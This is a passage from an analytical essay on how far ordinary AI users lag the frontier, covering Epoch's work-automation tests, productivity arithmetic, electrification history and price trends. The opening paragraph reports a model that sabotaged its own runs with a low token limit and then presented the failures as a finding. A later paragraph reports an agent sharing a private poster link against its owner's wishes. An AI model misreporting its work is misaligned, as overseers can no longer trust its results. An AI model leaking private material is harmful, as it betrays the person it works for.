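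*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

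Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model can therefore top a general index and still produce work that needs correction before use.

The result slightly understates what AI can do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Each time Epoch drops a task for this reason, the remaining set becomes harder to pass.

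The test also measures whether AI can replace an employee, while Mollick's claim is about AI with a person guiding it. A draft that meets most of the requirements can still save time. Suppose it gets a share q of the job right, checking it takes a share c of the time the whole job would take, and fixing the rest takes as long as doing that part from scratch. The saving is then

q − c.

With q at 0.65 and c at 0.2, the person saves 45% of the time. This is probably an overestimate, since the requirements a model misses tend to be the harder ones. More importantly, the formula assumes that the person can tell which parts are wrong. Someone who can't tell won't safely save any time until q is close to 1. Epoch's researchers can therefore benefit from a model that is almost good enough, long before the carpenter can rely on a model's legal argument.

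Some of the remaining obstacles are mundane. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an AI agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher gave AI a 50% chance of doing the whole job by mid-2028.

Results on paid freelance work also suggest that the unused capability is real but limited. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% when the index launched to 15.8% with Fable 5, partly because the newer models had better harnesses. At that rate, an unaided AI would fail about five projects in six. A client who hires a person for a project the AI could have completed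 leaves capability unused, but may have no way of knowing in advance which projects those are.

### Companies organised around people

In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Mollick puts more of the blame on organisations. Executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank all tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive in a year, but the company as a whole has not. These teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people, and they come into conflict with the legal, marketing and engineering departments.

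Mollick thinks the underlying problem is that AI is still a "single-player" technology, built for one person working with one AI or directing several agents. If 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no shared advantage. He describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it shared a link to an unfinished poster that its owner wanted to keep private and bothered senior people with minor problems.

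His account of the tiny teams is second-hand, and it comes from companies that adopted AI aggressively. Simple arithmetic shows what it would imply. If a share p of workers become k times as productive and everyone else stays the same, total output rises by

p(k − 1).

Three teams of three in a company of 10,000 make up 0.09% of the staff. If their output rose tenfold, the company's would rise by 0.8%, which could easily go unnoticed. A hundredfold gain would add almost 9%. If gains that large are common, either the rest of the company is blocking the extra work or much of that work has little value.

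Kevin Scott of Microsoft says that faster coding often just exposes slow steps elsewhere, such as fitting new software into existing systems, and that a large amount of AI output isn't necessarily worth anything. In Microsoft's account of his talk, he says that scaling up a model won't solve these problems.

### Productivity figures and electric motors

National statistics don't yet show a productivity boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. By the formula above, tenfold gains for 0.23% of workers would account for all of that growth. The figures are hard to reconcile with tenfold gains for even 1% of workers, but they are easily compatible with large gains for a tiny minority or small gains for many people.

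Epoch AI estimates that the statistics have understated US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in America. Correcting for this would raise growth in output per hour to roughly 2.5%. But the missing income comes from selling hardware to AI companies, so it isn't evidence that people who use AI get more done.

Electricity is the usual example of a long delay. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained little from it for decades. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, many factories used a large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more once they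 gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work.

The comparison fits Mollick's account of companies that give everyone an AI and otherwise carry on as before. But a company can adopt new software much faster than it can rebuild a factory, which could shorten the wait. On the other hand, electric motors didn't become several times more capable every year, and a company that reorganises around today's AI models may soon have to reorganise again.

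The four explanations of light use lead to different predictions.

| Main obstacle | What should happen if this is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know what AI can do | Training and better defaults raise use, even without a new model | More people got reasoning when GPT-5 chose it for them |
| The chatbot is the wrong product | Better models change little for light users, while specialised products change a lot | People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat |
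| The work isn't good enough | People hand over tasks one at a time as models reach the required standard | Epoch automates basic charts but not its other test tasks |
| Companies haven't reorganised | Small teams and new firms gain years before the wider economy does | Executives' stories and the history of electrification |

All four could be true of different people. Company politics barely affects a self-employed carpenter, so weak national productivity growth is poor evidence of whether the carpenter is missing out. The second and third obstacles matter more here, because the carpenter needs a product that prompts for the right documents and an answer that doesn't need an expert to correct it.

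### When progress speeds up

Even if everyone used AI well, people with older models would remain behind the frontier. The gap is

gap = yearly gain × lag.

When the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If that pace doubles, the lag must fall to three months to keep the gap at 7 points.

ChatGPT's free plan shows that a shorter lag doesn't always reduce the gap. In May 2026, the default free model was 13 months and about 18 points behind the best public model. By December, the lag had fallen to ten months. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so the free default, GPT-5.6 Luna, was still almost 18 points behind. If the frontier had stayed on its earlier trend line, the gap would have been about 13 points.

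The best score rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or about 27 points a year. That is nearly twice the earlier trend, but two models are weak evidence of a new rate. Epoch also changed how it fits the index a few days before Fable 5.2 came out (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

On METR's scale, the same lag has a more dramatic effect because the time horizon grows by multiplication. If the horizon doubles every d days, a user who is L days behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

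2^(L/d).

Suppose the frontier has a 16-hour horizon and has been doubling every 131 days. A model from 12 months earlier would have a horizon of 2.3 hours. If the frontier had instead been doubling every 65.5 days, the older model's horizon would be 20 minutes.

### A poorer user on the same path

The formula above treats the lag as fixed, but the lag may grow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers whose spending on computation keeps rising with developers on a fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms help both groups. The paper also compares people who run models on different budgets, which is closer to the position of someone who pays $20 a month indefinitely.

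Suppose that shared improvements multiply what a fixed budget can buy by a every year, and that extra spending raises the frontier's yearly multiple to b. If both sides start level, then after t years the poorer side has reached the point where the frontier was after ρt years, where

ρ = ln a ÷ ln b.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that hardware improves 1.36-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a is about 3.8. Frontier spending triples each year, which makes b about 11.4 and ρ about 0.55. The poorer side therefore progresses a little over half as fast as the frontier. It is 0.9 years behind after two years and 1.8 years behind after four.

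Whether this longer lag also means a larger gap in performance depends on the measure. Some measures, such as the percentage of tasks a model gets right, have a maximum. Both sides eventually approach it, so the gap closes. In chess, for example, expensive engines keep improving, but an engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger one.

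A measure without a maximum usually behaves differently. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on its growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than

ln(ln C),

where C is effective compute. For a measure that grows exactly this fast, the gap settles at a constant, ln(1/ρ), or about 0.6 with their estimates. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scale behind the ECI rises roughly with ln C, which is faster. At 14 points a year, a user who moves at 0.55 of the frontier's speed would fall another 6 points behind every year.

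The same two models can therefore be close on one measure and far apart on another. If a cheap model is right 99% of the time and an expensive one 99.9%, their scores are less than a point apart, but the cheap model makes ten times as many errors. The difference hardly matters to someone who asks one question, but a company that asks a million will have to deal with 9,000 more mistakes with the cheap model.

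Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the effect with METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months. On their assumptions, the gap in success on four-minute tasks peaked at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. For one-hour tasks, it would peak at about 34 points in late 2026, and for four-hour tasks at about 47 points around the start of 2028. The gap is larger and lasts longer for harder tasks. The researchers describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

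The model probably overstates lags because it assumes a fixed budget. Counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, it implies a lag of about 18 months by July 2026, while open-weight models trail by about six to ten months. Developers of open models have also increased their spending, and they can learn from the leading models' answers.

### A year's delay on fixed tasks

Turning the 16-hour and 2.3-hour horizons from the earlier example into chances of success requires an assumption about how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses an illustrative logistic slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length and the slope of about 0.6 that Fogelson and colleagues' assumptions imply.

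| Length of task for a human expert | Frontier model (slope 0.4) | Model from a year earlier (slope 0.4) | Gap | Gap with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 82% | 11 points | 7 points |
| 1 hour | 83% | 62% | 21 points | 24 points |
| 16 hours | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 34 points |

A sevenfold difference in horizon therefore matters far less to someone with ten-minute tasks than its size suggests. METR uses clean, automatically scored tasks, so the carpenter's real chances of success would probably be lower with either model.

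Faster progress widens the gap on a fixed task at first, then closes it sooner. The next table shows this for one-hour tasks, assuming a constant 12-month lag and a slope of 0.4. In both cases the frontier starts with a 16-hour horizon.

| | Gap now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 131 days | 21 points (83% against 62%) | 11 points (94% against 83%) | 4 points (98% against 94%) |
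| Horizon doubles every 65.5 days | 48 points (83% against 35%) | 15 points (98% against 83%) | 2 points (99.8% against 98%) |

People who keep using AI for the same everyday tasks tend to reach a point where better models make no difference to them. Mowshowitz says in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, long or complex work.

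But people's needs change as AI improves. In 2023, few people would have asked a chatbot to rebuild a library in 3D from videos. Someone who keeps attempting the longest job that AI can do will always notice a year's delay. Someone in direct competition will notice it too, because a slightly better bid can win the whole contract, even if the losing bid would have been good enough.

### What could shorten the lag or prolong it

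Falling prices are the clearest force narrowing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year, much faster than the 3.8-fold improvement in Fogelson and colleagues' model. If a fixed budget buys 13 times as much each year and frontier spending still triples, ρ rises from 0.55 to about 0.70. The poorer user then loses less than four months a year instead of more than five. Substituting 13 for 3.8 is rough, since prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

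Access to the newest models has become cheaper too. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reported that OpenAI offered Astra on its $20 plan, while Anthropic included Fable 5.1 only in plans costing at least $100 a month. Two months later, Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on every paid plan, according to Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol beat the original Astra on a test of challenging everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI designed that test, but its customers are most likely to benefit from gains on everyday tasks.

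Better defaults, such as the switch to Luna in August, help people who never change their settings. If the best models improved faster, OpenAI would have to replace its default model more often to keep the gap from growing.

Agents that need less guidance could reduce the amount of capability that users lose through lack of skill, which a shorter lag can't do. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. He used a single prompt that a non-programmer could have typed. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first try.

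Newer models aren't always easier to guide, though. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble identifying what the user wanted. OpenAI's Sam Altman has acknowledged that the company's new models need more work to be pleasant to use. In the ChatBench experiment, users got at most about a third of a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one. If that held for future models, the capability that users miss through lack of skill would grow with every upgrade, even for people who got each one on release day.

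Costly inference has the opposite effect to falling prices, because a laboratory or a rich company can run thousands of agents on a hard problem and most people can't. Fogelson and colleagues note that extra inference compute has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, which limits how much extra spending helps on a single task. The advantage is more durable for a company with a thousand separate tasks, because it can do them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6-fold in a year.

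Restricted releases lengthen the lag directly. The US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, about three weeks after its launch. A three-week delay puts users less than one ECI point further behind if progress runs at 14 points a year, and less than two points if it runs twice as fast. Laboratories and governments have most reason to hold back the models that advance furthest in dangerous skills, so faster progress could lengthen delays as well as increase how far users fall behind in each month of delay.
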